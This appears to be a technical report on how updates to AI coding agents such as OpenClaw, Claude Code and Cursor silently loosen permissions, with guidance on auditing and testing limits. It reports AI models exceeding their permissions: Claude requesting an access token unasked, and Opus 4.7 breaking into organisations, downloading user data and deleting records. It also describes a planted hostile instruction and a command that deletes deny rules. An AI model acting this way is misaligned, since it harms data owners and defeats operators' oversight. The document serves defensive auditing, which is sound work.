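In NordLayer's other case, an organisation's MCP connection appeared to keep an assistant out of internal documentation. An employee asked whether an API token would provide access instead, and it did. The organisation had restricted one route to the documents but left another open. Most of the responsibility for using the open route lies with the employee, who suggested it. NordLayer sells the product that found both cases, so it benefits from publicising them, but the mistakes are ordinary.

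In a more prominent disclosure from the same period, Anthropic and officials in Georgia confirmed on 25 October that Claude had collected aggregate vote counts from a state website during an internal statistics project. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Permissions* reports that a public dashboard gave an access token to any visitor, and that Claude requested one without being asked. It attributes the request to the model and names no faulty setting, so this incident doesn't belong with the others. A list of permitted websites might have stopped it, but some stricter setting would help in almost any incident, so that isn't enough to make this a settings problem.

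### What companies find and choose to disclose

A confirmed incident is good evidence that a setting allowed real harm, because no researcher arranged the conditions. It can also show whether a proposed fix addresses the cause, which Replit's separate databases did. It is very weak evidence of how often such harm occurs. Anthropic originally searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Six divided by 141,006 isn't the risk from an open connection, because the search covered runs where internet access was possible, and the July report doesn't state how many actually had it.

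Many incidents probably go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed the January incident. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity, but few companies that deploy agents keep records on that scale.

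Disclosure also depends on outside pressure. Meta confirmed its incident on the day The Information reported it, according to The News. The Hatch incidents also became public through the press, and outsiders might otherwise never have learned of the password change or the remedies.

Even a detailed company report can change in important ways. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had obtained access to several hundred rows of production data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. This gives it a chance to check the faulty setting and Anthropic's account of how the models behaved, including in runs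 the company didn't select for publication.

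## Release notes and bug reports on what updates change

Updates usually keep settings that are saved in a settings file. A setting that isn't saved there takes the running version's default, so an update can change it without editing any file. However, migration tools have dropped some saved settings, and vendors have changed system prompts and the meaning of existing settings.

There is little reason to doubt a vendor's announcement that it changed a default. A release note that lists a bug fix is good evidence that the bug existed, but it rarely gives the number of people affected. One user's report that an update reset a setting is much weaker evidence, because the user may have misremembered the old setting or changed it by accident.

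| Case | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2026.3.2, March 2026 | Fewer tools for new local installs; another feature on by default | Release note |
| OpenClaw 2026.9.2, September 2026 | Agents can read each other's conversations by default | Release note |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Auto mode became the default on some plans | Vendor statement |
| OpenClaw's repair tool, before 2026.9.1 | Some agents' own settings fell back to global defaults | Release note |
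| Cursor, August 2025 | "Ask Every Time" became "Use Allowlist" | One user report |
| Antigravity 2.0.3, Google's coding environment | The screen showed "Full Access" after users chose a stricter mode | Several user reports, no vendor confirmation |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, July 2025 | Old instructions returned to the prompt | Vendor statement, quoted in the press |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | The system prompt limited the length of replies | Vendor statement |
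| Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0, July 2025 | A release contained a hostile instruction | Vendor bulletin |

### Unset values follow the new default

OpenClaw runs its agents through a Gateway, a server process that several people can share. In September 2026, version 2026.9.2 changed two defaults that control whether agents on the same Gateway can see each other's conversations. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, an omitted `tools.sessions.visibility` now means `all` instead of `agent`, which limits an agent to its own conversations, and an omitted `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` now means true instead of false. Agents that have the session tools can then list, read, search and message other agents' sessions, including other users' transcripts.

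Consider three operators whose agents could see only their own conversations before the upgrade:

| Settings file | What an agent can reach after the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Omits both settings | Every agent's conversations |
| Sets `visibility` to `agent` | Its own conversations, as before |
| Sets only `agentToAgent.enabled` to false | Its own conversations and those of helper agents it started |

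The second operator had pinned the setting by writing out a value that matched the default, so the line made no difference until the default changed. The first operator had left the setting unset, and nothing in the agents' behaviour before the upgrade would have revealed the difference. Deleting a line because it repeats the default can therefore change an agent's behaviour months later, when an upgrade changes that default.

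A written restriction on OpenClaw can also lapse. An operator can list the agents that may cooperate, but deleting an agent can empty the list. An empty list permits every pair of agents to cooperate, whereas a fail-safe default would permit none.

In February 2026, similar access had been treated as a vulnerability. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates as medium severity a problem that let OpenClaw's session tools reach more sessions than some operators of shared agents had intended. The September default doesn't strictly contradict this, since OpenClaw assumes that everyone on one Gateway trusts the others and tells users who don't trust each other to run separate Gateways. But an operator who installed the February fix could reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

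OpenClaw put a warning about two changed defaults near the top of the September release notes. The placement matters because the release combined 1,245 pull requests, and few operators would read a list that long to find the changes.

### A stricter default for new installs

A vendor can also apply a new default only to new installs. In version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw made `messaging` the default tool profile, or starting set of tools, for new local installs. These installs no longer started with broad coding and system tools unless the user configured them.

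The same OpenClaw release turned on ACP dispatch, which routes turns of a conversation to other agents through the Agent Client Protocol. The change applied to both new and existing installs unless the operator had explicitly disabled the feature. The release also closed a gap that had let a sandboxed session start an ACP session on the host, outside the sandbox.

Some existing users then reported missing tools. A third-party guide, CoClaw's *OpenClaw not using tools after update*, attributes this to the messaging profile, which it says applied to new installs and "some onboarding paths". CoClaw cites two GitHub reports. In one, an agent lost the tools for running commands and reading and writing files, and could only chat. In the other, the agent could not read a file in its own workspace. The suggested fix was to change the profile to `coding` if it was set to `messaging`.

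The blog post *OpenClaw Tools Permissions* describes the same symptoms after an upgrade, with chat working but commands and web tools failing. It lists the messaging profile as a likely cause, along with an overly strict command policy and programs that the Gateway couldn't find.

The reports show that people who considered themselves existing users ended up with the default for new users, or something very like it. This doesn't prove that the upgrade overwrote a saved profile. The release note ties the change to onboarding, so some affected users may have rerun setup after upgrading, and others may never have set a profile.

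The blog post also shows how a stricter default can backfire. According to the post, switching the profile to `full` quickly restores many capabilities. It also offers a debugging configuration that allows all tools and turns off approval for commands. The post advises against using that configuration in production, but a frustrated user could easily copy it anyway and end up with an agent that has fewer restrictions than before the update.

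### Claude Code's move to auto mode

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default in less than five months. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026 for Team customers and made it generally available on 10 July. At first, users of the desktop app and the VS Code extension had to turn it on in settings before they could select it.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, a change it justified with its tests of the classifier. What happened next depended on what the user had already chosen:

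- Someone who had never set a default mode got a notice in the product, and new sessions started in auto mode.
- Someone who had set another default might get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch.
- Where a default was pinned, including one that a Team administrator had set in managed settings, nothing changed.

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between a default that a user has set and one that is pinned. A user's own choice may remain after the update only until they accept the offer to switch, while an administrator's choice in managed settings doesn't depend on how each user answers that offer.

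Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider temporarily kept the old default so that administrators could review the change. On 22 October Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. A user who had pinned a mode in Claude Code would be wise to check the other apps separately.

Anthropic's documentation lists the configuration value for Manual mode as `default`, which is easy to misread. A settings file containing `"defaultMode": "default"` selects Manual mode rather than Anthropic's current default. Someone who removes the line because it looks redundant could therefore move the next session into auto mode. Writing `manual` is clearer, but that alias requires version 2.1.200 or later.

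### Values that keep their names but change their effect

Pinning a value preserves the text in the file. It doesn't preserve everything the vendor's software does with that text.

OpenClaw's September release expanded what Full Access permits. When a user asks an agent to change an OpenClaw setting, a session with Full Access can now make the change without a separate approval card, even if Full Access comes from the configured default. Tool policies and other restrictions still apply, and restricted sessions still need approval. But an operator who chose Full Access in August agreed to somewhat less than it permits in September, and the difference affects the agent's own configuration.

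Other changes of this kind make agents safer. In March, OpenClaw made a sandbox's main workspace read-only unless the operator had set its access to `rw` (read and write). Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier new rules for handling secrets and more information about where a push will send code, though the setting in a user's file is still `auto`.

An update can also add a protection that has no effect until someone configures it. Claude Code 2.1.113, the April 2026 release that made deny rules match wrapped commands, also introduced `sandbox.network.deniedDomains`. According to Anthropic, this setting blocks specific domains even when a broader rule would permit them. The list starts empty, so even an operator who configured Claude Code carefully in 2025 gets no benefit from the setting until they add domains to it.

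### Reported resets and confirmed ones

In August 2025 a Cursor user reported that an update had loosened the agent's permissions. In the forum post *Latest update reset settings around deletion, Cursor deleted files*, the user wrote that they had chosen "Ask Every Time" at installation and later found the setting at "Use Allowlist", with nothing on the list. The agent had deleted a file without asking, and Cursor's undo function didn't restore it, so the user recovered it through Git.

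The user reported both a deletion and a settings reset, but the deletion doesn't prove the reset. The user presumed that an automatic update between versions 1.2.4 and 1.4.3 had changed the setting, but didn't see it happen. The agent may instead have used its own file tools for the deletion, which an allowlist for shell commands might not cover. The only reply was that the user could select "Ask every time" again, which neither confirmed nor denied a reset.

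The Antigravity case is probably a display fault. In the forum thread *Antigravity 2.0.3*, a user wrote that after an update the "Agent Security" setting went back to "Full Access" whenever they reopened the settings. Two others had the same problem on new or clean installs, which had no earlier choice for an update to overwrite. A fourth user checked the saved settings and found the stricter choice there.

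Only one person reported that check, and the thread contains no confirmation from Google. If the check is right, the agent was probably running under the limits its users had chosen, but they had no easy way to know that. Another participant replied that even a visual bug was reason enough not to trust the app.

A display that makes an agent look more restricted than it is would be more dangerous. OpenClaw seems to have had this problem briefly at the start of sessions. The security changes listed in its *v2026.9.1* include a fix to show inherited Full Access as active as soon as a session opens. Before the fix, a user could presumably have started work without realising the session had Full Access.

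OpenClaw also provides better evidence than either forum that maintenance can discard saved settings. Its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, silently dropped some agents' knowledge paths and session-memory choices from older configurations, leaving those agents on the global defaults. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.9.1. Depending on the defaults, an affected agent could have searched more or less material than its operator had chosen.

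An earlier fix concerned file permissions on macOS. Reinstalling the Gateway's background service after an update could replace the owner-only permissions OpenClaw intended with the operating system's default, which normally lets other accounts on the same Mac read newly created files. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.2 by writing the stricter setting into the service's configuration. The consequences would have been slight on a laptop with one user and more serious on a shared machine.

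### Renamed and retired keys

Agents store settings under named keys, which vendors sometimes rename or remove. When a key is renamed, a migration reads the old key, writes its value under the new name and deletes the old entry. Problems arise when the new setting can't express everything the old one could, when the settings file contains both keys, or when the vendor has removed the setting.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* covers two of these situations. If the old and new keys conflict, the repair command keeps the new key's value, so an operator who had kept editing the old key would lose those edits. If OpenClaw has retired a tuning value, the setting returns to the built-in default, even if somebody had chosen another number. OpenClaw asked people with retired keys to run the command before 18 September 2026, and its list of changes includes applying safe migrations automatically when the Gateway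 starts.

When a new setting has no equivalent for the old value, a migration can at best report the mismatch. OpenClaw's WhatsApp connection once had its own setting for when to acknowledge a message with an emoji, but the shared setting that replaced it doesn't cover every case. Since version 2026.9.1, the repair command warns when it can't preserve the old choice. This example is trivial, but a migration of permission rules could fail in the same way.

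The repair command may also lack the access it needs to move a value. OpenClaw 2026.9.2 no longer accepts a key that controlled titles for tool activity, and operators must remove it even if it is set to false. The repair command can remove the key in supported configurations, but a key in a managed or included file may need to be changed at its source, such as a file that an administrator distributes to many machines.

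Before version 2026.8.1, a malformed configuration file could cause an even broader loss. If the file contained only a single bare value instead of a set of keys, OpenClaw could load its defaults and run without any of the operator's restrictions. OpenClaw now refuses to start with such a file and shows where the error is.

The August release also has a sensible rule for plugins. If an updated plugin asks for new capabilities, OpenClaw keeps the old version running until someone reviews the request. The general `--yes` option, which answers yes to prompts, doesn't approve new capabilities, so an unattended script can't grant them by accident. OpenClaw didn't apply this rule to its own September update, which gave agents access to more conversations without waiting for approval. The warning in the release notes was helpful, but operators had to read it and act before upgrading.

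### Prompts that vendors change

A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can change the system prompt without installing anything on a user's device. xAI did this by mistake with Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code that Grok depended on restored deprecated instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot. During that time, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler.

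xAI identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. Some told Grok to reply like a human and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led the chatbot to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. The update had therefore given text from strangers more influence over the model, which is also what makes prompt injection effective.

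Users could not pin a setting or postpone the update. xAI later published the new system prompt on GitHub, so outsiders can read it and follow changes, but the published copy doesn't prove which prompt the server is using. The account of the cause comes entirely from xAI, although the offensive posts were public.

Anthropic made a much milder prompt change on 16 April 2026, when it added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The model was told to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality.

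After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction, a 25-word limit, in the release of 20 April, four days after adding it. In its post, Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or report anything about safety. The limit may also give users less explanation of what the agent is about to do, but Anthropic gives no measurement of that.

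The same post describes a changed default that lasted longer. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) from high to medium, to prevent delays so long that the program seemed frozen. A dialog explained the change. When users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

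Anthropic told users about the new default, medium effort, and made it easy to change, yet most kept it. Some may have preferred it because it was faster and used less of their allowance. But vendors can't assume that a notice will lead people who dislike a new default to change it.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The agent became forgetful and sometimes made odd tool choices. Over the next three weeks, complaints looked inconsistent because the bug, the lower effort level and the length limit affected different groups of users at different times. At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of Claude Code.

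Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will roll out gradually after a trial period. These measures should catch more losses of coding quality, but they would catch a loss of caution only if the evaluations test for it.

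### A hostile instruction in Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025, a release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code contained a hostile instruction that an outsider had planted. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the malicious code to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had more permissions than the build needed. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

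The code reached users but couldn't run because it contained a syntax error. AWS concluded that the code had changed no services or customer environments. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific, and anyone with a copy of the extension can examine the code. AWS published a hash that identifies the affected file.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 to prevent new installations. Existing copies remained, so AWS told customers to stop using 1.84.0 and any versions others had derived from it.

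None of the safeguards described in the bulletin stopped the code before release, and it failed only because the attacker made a mistake. Pinned settings would have been a poor defence against a working version, because the code shipped as part of the product and could have bypassed the product's rules. A container or virtual machine around the whole editor could still have limited the damage.

The original weakness, like many of the agent flaws, was a permission set too broadly, but it was in the vendor's build system, so no customer could have found it by checking their own configuration.

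### Updating at once or waiting

Automatic updates would quickly spread a working version of the Amazon Q attack, but they also deliver fixes quickly, as they did for the Claude Code flaw that let a project run code before the user had trusted it. Whether delaying updates is safer depends on how soon a vendor notices its mistakes and how soon attackers learn about the flaws it has fixed.

OpenClaw had a serious flaw of the second kind in January 2026. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious web page could steal an access token and take over the Gateway if a user followed one link. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, and the details became public on 3 February. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation, but most of the exposed instances SecurityScorecard counted in February were still running older versions.

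Staying on an old version can also leave some pinned settings unenforced. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44998* describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.4.20 that let some bundled tools bypass the operator's tool profile, allow and deny lists, and sandbox policies. An operator who stayed on the March release to avoid further changes would have kept every restriction in the settings file, but the program would not have enforced all of them.

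Suppose a company installs each update seven days after its release. The table is based on the assumptions that the fix in OpenClaw 2026.1.29 came out on 29 January, a date inferred from the version number, and that Anthropic's changes arrived with new versions of Claude Code.

| Change | What happened next | Effect of waiting seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | xAI disabled the chatbot after 16 hours | None, since the change was on xAI's servers |
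| Claude Code's length limit | Anthropic removed it after 4 days | The company can skip it |
| Claude Code's bug with deleted reasoning | Anthropic fixed it after 15 days | The company gets it a week late |
| Claude Code's lower effort default | Anthropic reversed it after 34 days | The company gets it a week late |
| Fix for OpenClaw's January flaw | Details became public after 5 days | The company remains vulnerable for 2 days after disclosure |
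| OpenClaw's September defaults | Deliberate change | The company has a week to pin the old values |

In these cases, a week's delay avoids only one mistake completely, and that mistake was fairly harmless. The two days of exposure to a published attack are a much greater risk. A longer delay would avoid more bad releases but leave known flaws open for longer. Six cases across different products are too few to establish the best waiting period, but they suggest that delaying every update by the same amount is a crude policy.

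OpenClaw 2026.9.2 contains security fixes as well as the broader access to conversations. One fix stops people with limited roles from reading someone else's draft conversation by using its identifier. Another blocks the installation of a plugin whose expected checksum can't be verified. An operator who pins session visibility to `agent` before upgrading can install these fixes immediately and keep the old limit on access.

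Pinning settings works only for changes that operators know about, and someone has to identify the important settings and keep their values in a file. If operators pin everything, a vendor's safer new defaults have no effect. For example, an operator who had pinned OpenClaw's old, broad tool profile for every new machine in February would have missed the stricter profile in March. It makes more sense to pin the limits that matter most and leave preferences unset.

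Vendors could make the choice easier by releasing security fixes separately from new features, as the Cyber Resilience Act will require where technically feasible. A slower release channel can also help if it still receives the fixes promptly. OpenClaw has a channel called extended-stable, but the August notes list a fix to keep such installs on their channel, which suggests that some updates had moved them off it. They also list fixes to stop update previews from changing local files. Since even the tools for controlling updates can alter an installation, it is still worth checking it after each update.

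### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The published cases can't establish how often an update loosens an agent's settings, because a rate requires the number of updates as well as the number of failures. OpenClaw's release notes don't give the number of people who ran the faulty repair command, and Cursor's forum has no full count of users whose settings survived the August update.

Reports on forums and issue trackers are also a biased sample, and they probably over-represent updates that tighten settings. When an update removes tools, users notice as soon as the agent refuses to work. CoClaw found two such reports on GitHub by 6 March, a few days after the OpenClaw release. When an update removes an approval prompt, the agent works more smoothly and the user may never realise anything changed; the Cursor user noticed only after losing a file.

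Changes on a vendor's servers are even harder to count. Grok's failure was obvious because its replies were public and extreme. But users could miss a prompt change that made an agent slightly more willing to use its tools, and they wouldn't have the old prompt for comparison.

People would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Claude Code's switch to auto mode worked as Anthropic intended, but users who wanted to approve each command and had never pinned Manual mode lost that control. Counting deliberate changes could add a very large number of failures in a day from one announcement, while counting only bugs would exclude OpenClaw's shared conversations, which exposed more data than most of the bugs did.

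Researchers could measure part of the problem by installing an old version of an agent, giving every setting a non-default value, upgrading, and comparing the effective configuration before and after. Repeating the test with every setting unset would show which defaults had changed. For products that keep old versions available, this would give a reliable result for each pair of versions, but it wouldn't show how many people had made that upgrade or which settings they had set explicitly.

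## How to audit and reset an agent's configuration

To find out how a vendor's changes affected a particular installation, an operator needs a record of the settings they approved and a way to test whether the limits still hold, because release notes describe only the changes themselves.

### Seven steps for a first audit

1. List every agent, its owner and the credentials it can use, including agents in automated builds and on hosted platforms. Credentials largely determine how much damage an agent can do, and without an owner nobody can say which permissions it needs.
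2. Obtain the effective configuration on each machine. A settings file leaves out every value that follows a default, and a higher-priority source may override the values it contains.
3. Mark which limits the software enforces and which are only instructions to the model. Deny rules, sandbox boundaries and restricted logins belong in the first group, and lines in CLAUDE.md or a system prompt belong in the second.
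4. Remove permissions that nobody uses. They don't help the user, but a prompt injection can still exploit them.
5. Write out the important values, even those that match the default, so that a new default can't change them.
6. Move those values to managed settings, which users and projects can't override.
7. Stop the agent from writing to the settings files that remain.

Michael Scott, security chief of Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data, also starts with credentials. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says he first asks which identity an agent operates under and whether it belongs to the agent or to a user. He also asks whether the permissions disappear when the work is finished. Identity matters because two laptops with identical settings files can carry very different risks if their users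 have different access. Scott's approach is one practitioner's opinion, but Hagverdiyev's experiment supports the emphasis on credentials.

In step 2, an auditor can read the wrong file because OpenClaw's command-line program and its Gateway can use different configuration directories. An audit from the command line could then describe settings that the running agent never loads. OpenClaw versions 2026.9.1 and later compare the two locations before certain setup actions and show both if they differ.

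Step 3 usually turns a few instructions into deny rules. Yan's survey suggests that most of the others will have no matching control, so the operator has to treat them as advice. OWASP also recommends searching these files for lines that weaken security, such as an instruction to disable a safety feature.

Usage data from Anthropic and UpGuard suggests that permissions accumulate, which is the reason for step 4, but nobody has measured how much harm removing them prevents. An operator who can't tell which saved rules are still in use can delete all the allow rules and let users approve the necessary ones again. Deny rules should stay, since an unused one does no harm.

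An experiment by Fei and colleagues directly supports step 7. They tested a shell command that deleted the operator's deny rule from Claude Code's settings file. The restriction failed in all six runs with the sandbox off and in none of the six with a strict sandbox. Marking the file as read-only is much weaker protection, because a command running under the user's account can usually make the file writable again. Having an administrator's account own the file is safer, provided the agent's user has no administrator rights.

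### Managed settings in Claude Code

An example policy in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* denies reads of `.env` and a `secrets` directory, turns off bypass mode, and sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files. The ignored rules apparently include a project's own deny rules, so an administrator should copy the useful ones into the policy first.

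An administrator can deliver the policy through the claude.ai console, device-management software or a file in a system directory. On Windows, Claude Code can also use a registry value as a last resort, but users can edit that value.

By default, Claude Code takes nearly all its managed settings from the first source that contains any. It checks for a console policy, then one from device management, then a file. If somebody uses the console only to choose a model, that one setting can make Claude Code ignore a whole file of deny rules without warning.

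Since version 2.1.242, `/status` has listed the source in force and any sources that Claude Code skipped. If an administrator sets `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source, Claude Code combines the deny lists and applies the strictest value of each lock. Merging also adds allow rules and hooks from the lower sources, so it's safe only if administrators control all of those sources.

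Where a policy must be stored depends on where the agent runs. A session on Anthropic's servers doesn't read a policy stored on a laptop. Cowork sessions never fetch the console policy, but by default they read the one on the user's machine. A company that uses both kinds of session needs its policy in the console and on users' machines.

Claude Code drops most invalid entries in a policy and enforces the valid ones, but it applies nothing from a file that isn't valid JSON. A few keys fail closed. For instance, if the whole list of allowed MCP servers is invalid, Claude Code admits no servers. Anthropic doesn't include `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` among those keys, so a typo in its value would apparently remove the protection. The `claude doctor` command lists the dropped entries.

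### Managed settings in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, in a copy from June 2026, distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults. Users can change the defaults during a session, but Codex restores them when it next starts. Any limit that has to hold therefore belongs in the requirements.

Codex requirements can restrict the approval and sandbox modes, block reads of particular paths, and allow only approved MCP servers. Codex checks both a server's name and its command or address, so a different program can't gain approval by using an approved name. On native Windows, the read restriction applies to Codex's own file tools but not to shell commands.

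Companies on a Business or Enterprise plan can store requirements with OpenAI, but Codex runs without them if the download fails and the machine has no valid cached copy. A new laptop on a poor connection could therefore start without the company's limits. A second copy in the machine's own `requirements.toml` should prevent this, because Codex uses that file for any field the online requirements leave unset.

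### Detecting later changes

After the audit, the team should save a baseline containing the effective configuration, the team's own system prompts and instruction files, the description of every MCP tool, and the version of each program. Tool descriptions belong in the baseline because the model reads them and a server can change them later. OWASP calls such a change a "rug-pull" when it is harmful, and recommends comparing snapshots to catch it. It also advises watching for servers that offer a tool with the same name as a trusted tool.

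The team should sign the baseline with a key the agent can't reach. A plain hash reveals a changed file only if the recorded hash is protected from tampering, since anyone who can rewrite both can hide the change. A separate repository is a good place to store the baseline if it requires signed commits and the agent can't write to it. Its history also shows who changed each rule and why.

An agent's own records may not show who changed a rule. Fei and colleagues deleted a deny rule from Claude Code twice, once through a remote answer to a prompt and once through a local script. Both runs left the same rules in place and produced session logs with the same fields. The team suggests that vendors record authorship through signed rules or a separate settings tier for each party.

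After each update, the team should compare the effective configuration, not just the settings files, with the baseline. The comparison has to be automatic because updates can be frequent. Claude Code, for example, went from version 2.1.110 in April 2026 to 2.1.327 in November, roughly one version number a day. A script can check every release so that people review only the differences.

OpenClaw's *Policy* describes a tool for checking an agent's configuration. The operator writes requirements in a file, such as a list of approved MCP servers, and `openclaw policy check` compares the configuration with them. If the check passes, the operator records one hash for the requirements and another for the accepted result. `openclaw policy watch` then repeats the check every two seconds by default and reports any mismatch.

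The checker counts an unset sandbox mode as `off`, the default, so a file with no sandbox setting fails a rule that requires a sandbox. If the checker can't observe something a rule depends on, it reports that instead of passing the rule. Adding new kinds of rules can change the accepted hash, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the agent's settings have changed.

OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* calls a recorded clean check "durable audit evidence". That is true only if the record is stored where the agent can't alter it, because the record uses hashes rather than signatures.

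The policy tool also only reports problems and doesn't block anything. Scott suggests asking vendors whether a product can prevent improper access or will only report it afterwards. The check may miss some runs because, according to OpenClaw, the command `openclaw agent exec` gives each run its own configuration, with the agent sandbox off and commands fully allowed on the Gateway's machine.

Cisco's DefenseClaw compares snapshots in much the same way. According to *Drift detection*, it stores a hash of all the files in skills and plugins, along with details such as the internet addresses in their code. For an MCP server, it stores only the configured entry and its address. If a remote server changed its tools but kept the same address, the snapshot would stay the same, although the scan that runs alongside might detect the change.

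### What OpenClaw's security audit finds

A comparison can't reveal a mistake that was already in the baseline. OpenClaw has a separate command, `openclaw security audit`, that looks for settings known to be risky. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, several of its checks find configurations that look stricter than they are:

- The operator has configured a Docker sandbox, but sandbox mode is off.
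- The operator has disabled the tools for writing and editing files, but the agent can still run commands with no sandbox to limit what they write.
- A list of forbidden commands for connected devices contains patterns, but OpenClaw matches only exact names, so those entries block nothing.

The audit also reports when the September defaults still let agents reach each other's conversations. In a plain setup with several agents, this finding has the lowest severity, `info`, so an operator who looks only at warnings would miss it.

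An ordinary audit reads files and doesn't contact the running Gateway. The `--deep` option adds live checks and any checks that plugins supply. Operators can suppress findings they accept, and the report always includes a note when suppressions are active. A suppression can still hide a real problem, particularly if the agent is allowed to run the command that adds it.

The `--fix` option makes only a few repairs, such as tightening file permissions and restricting open group chats to approved senders. It doesn't disable tools or change how the Gateway is exposed to the network. OpenClaw gives no figures for how many dangerous configurations the audit catches, so a clean report means only that the audit found none of the problems it checks for.

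### Three harmless tests

A settings screen shows the configured settings, though in the Antigravity case it may not have shown even those. It can't show that a sandbox failed to start, or that a rule blocks one way of reading a file but leaves another open. An auditor can find these failures by attempting something the limits should block.

The team needs a file containing a random string instead of a real secret, a location outside the project, and a web server it controls. All three actions in the first column below should fail.

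| Test | Control, which should succeed | What an unexpected result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dummy secret | Read an ordinary project file | A deny rule that covers the file tool but not scripts |
| Write a file outside the project | Write a file inside it | A sandbox that is off or didn't start |
| Contact the test server | Contact a permitted server | Missing network limits, or a policy that isn't in force |

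Without the controls, a test can appear to pass for the wrong reason, such as the connection failing because the test server is down. Each test should use every route available to the agent, including its file tools, a shell command, a script and any local MCP server, because a limit on one route may not apply to another.

The tester also has to establish what stopped the action. A model may itself decline to open a file called `passwords.txt`, which leaves the deny rule untested. A neutral filename makes this less likely, and the tester should confirm in the log that the harness or the operating system refused the attempt. In auto mode with no sandbox, the classifier may block a script once and approve it the next time, so a single refusal doesn't prove that the script will always be blocked.

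With Codex, `codex sandbox` runs the tests without involving the model. On an unmodified installation, the second and third tests should fail under OpenAI's documented default limits. The first may well succeed unless someone has blocked reads of that file.

The work of Eykholt and colleagues is the best evidence for testing an agent as well as reviewing its settings. A review of the GitHub assistant's settings would have found several safeguards, none of which stopped the testers. The testers' attacks were far more elaborate than these three tests, but an attempt to contact a test server would have exposed the unrestricted connections in both products. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because there may be another way around the same limit.

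### A team of ten before and after an update

This team is invented, but its settings behave as Anthropic documents. Ten developers use Claude Code on Linux laptops to maintain a web shop. Nine sign in through a Team plan and the tenth uses a cloud provider. In July 2026, after an audit, the administrator puts this policy file on every laptop:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Read(./secrets/**)", "Bash(git push *)"],
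    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

The administrator leaves the permission mode unset because Manual is the default. At the end of August, the team updates Claude Code and compares each laptop with the baseline.

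| Item | July | After the update | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy source on nine laptops | File | Console, with the file skipped | A manager had chosen a model in the console |
| Permission mode on the same nine | Manual | Auto | The default changed and the value was unset |
| One developer's old rule allowing any `rm` command | Ignored | In force | The setting that ignored it is in the skipped file |
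| Tools from a documentation MCP server | Search | Search and upload | The server had a new version |
| Policy source and mode on the tenth laptop | File, Manual | File, Manual | It doesn't fetch the console policy, and its provider kept the old default |

Only the second difference comes from the new default in Claude Code. The policy file and the developer's own settings file match the July copies exactly, so comparing the files would not have revealed the first three differences.

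The team then repeats the July tests, with the dummy secret in the `secrets` directory.

| Test | July, all laptops | August, nine laptops | August, tenth laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file tool reads the dummy secret | Refused | Succeeds | Refused |
| A script reads it | Refused | Succeeds on some | Refused |
| A script writes to the home directory | Refused | Succeeds on some | Refused |
| A script contacts the test server | Refused | Succeeds on some | Refused |
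| The project's own tests run | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The nine laptops have lost their deny rules and sandbox. The file tool can read the secret without approval because the file is inside the project. The classifier decides whether each script may run, which explains the mixed results. Nobody noticed a problem because the agent worked as well as before and interrupted people less.

The administrator asks the nine developers to stop their agents and then makes a separate decision about each difference:

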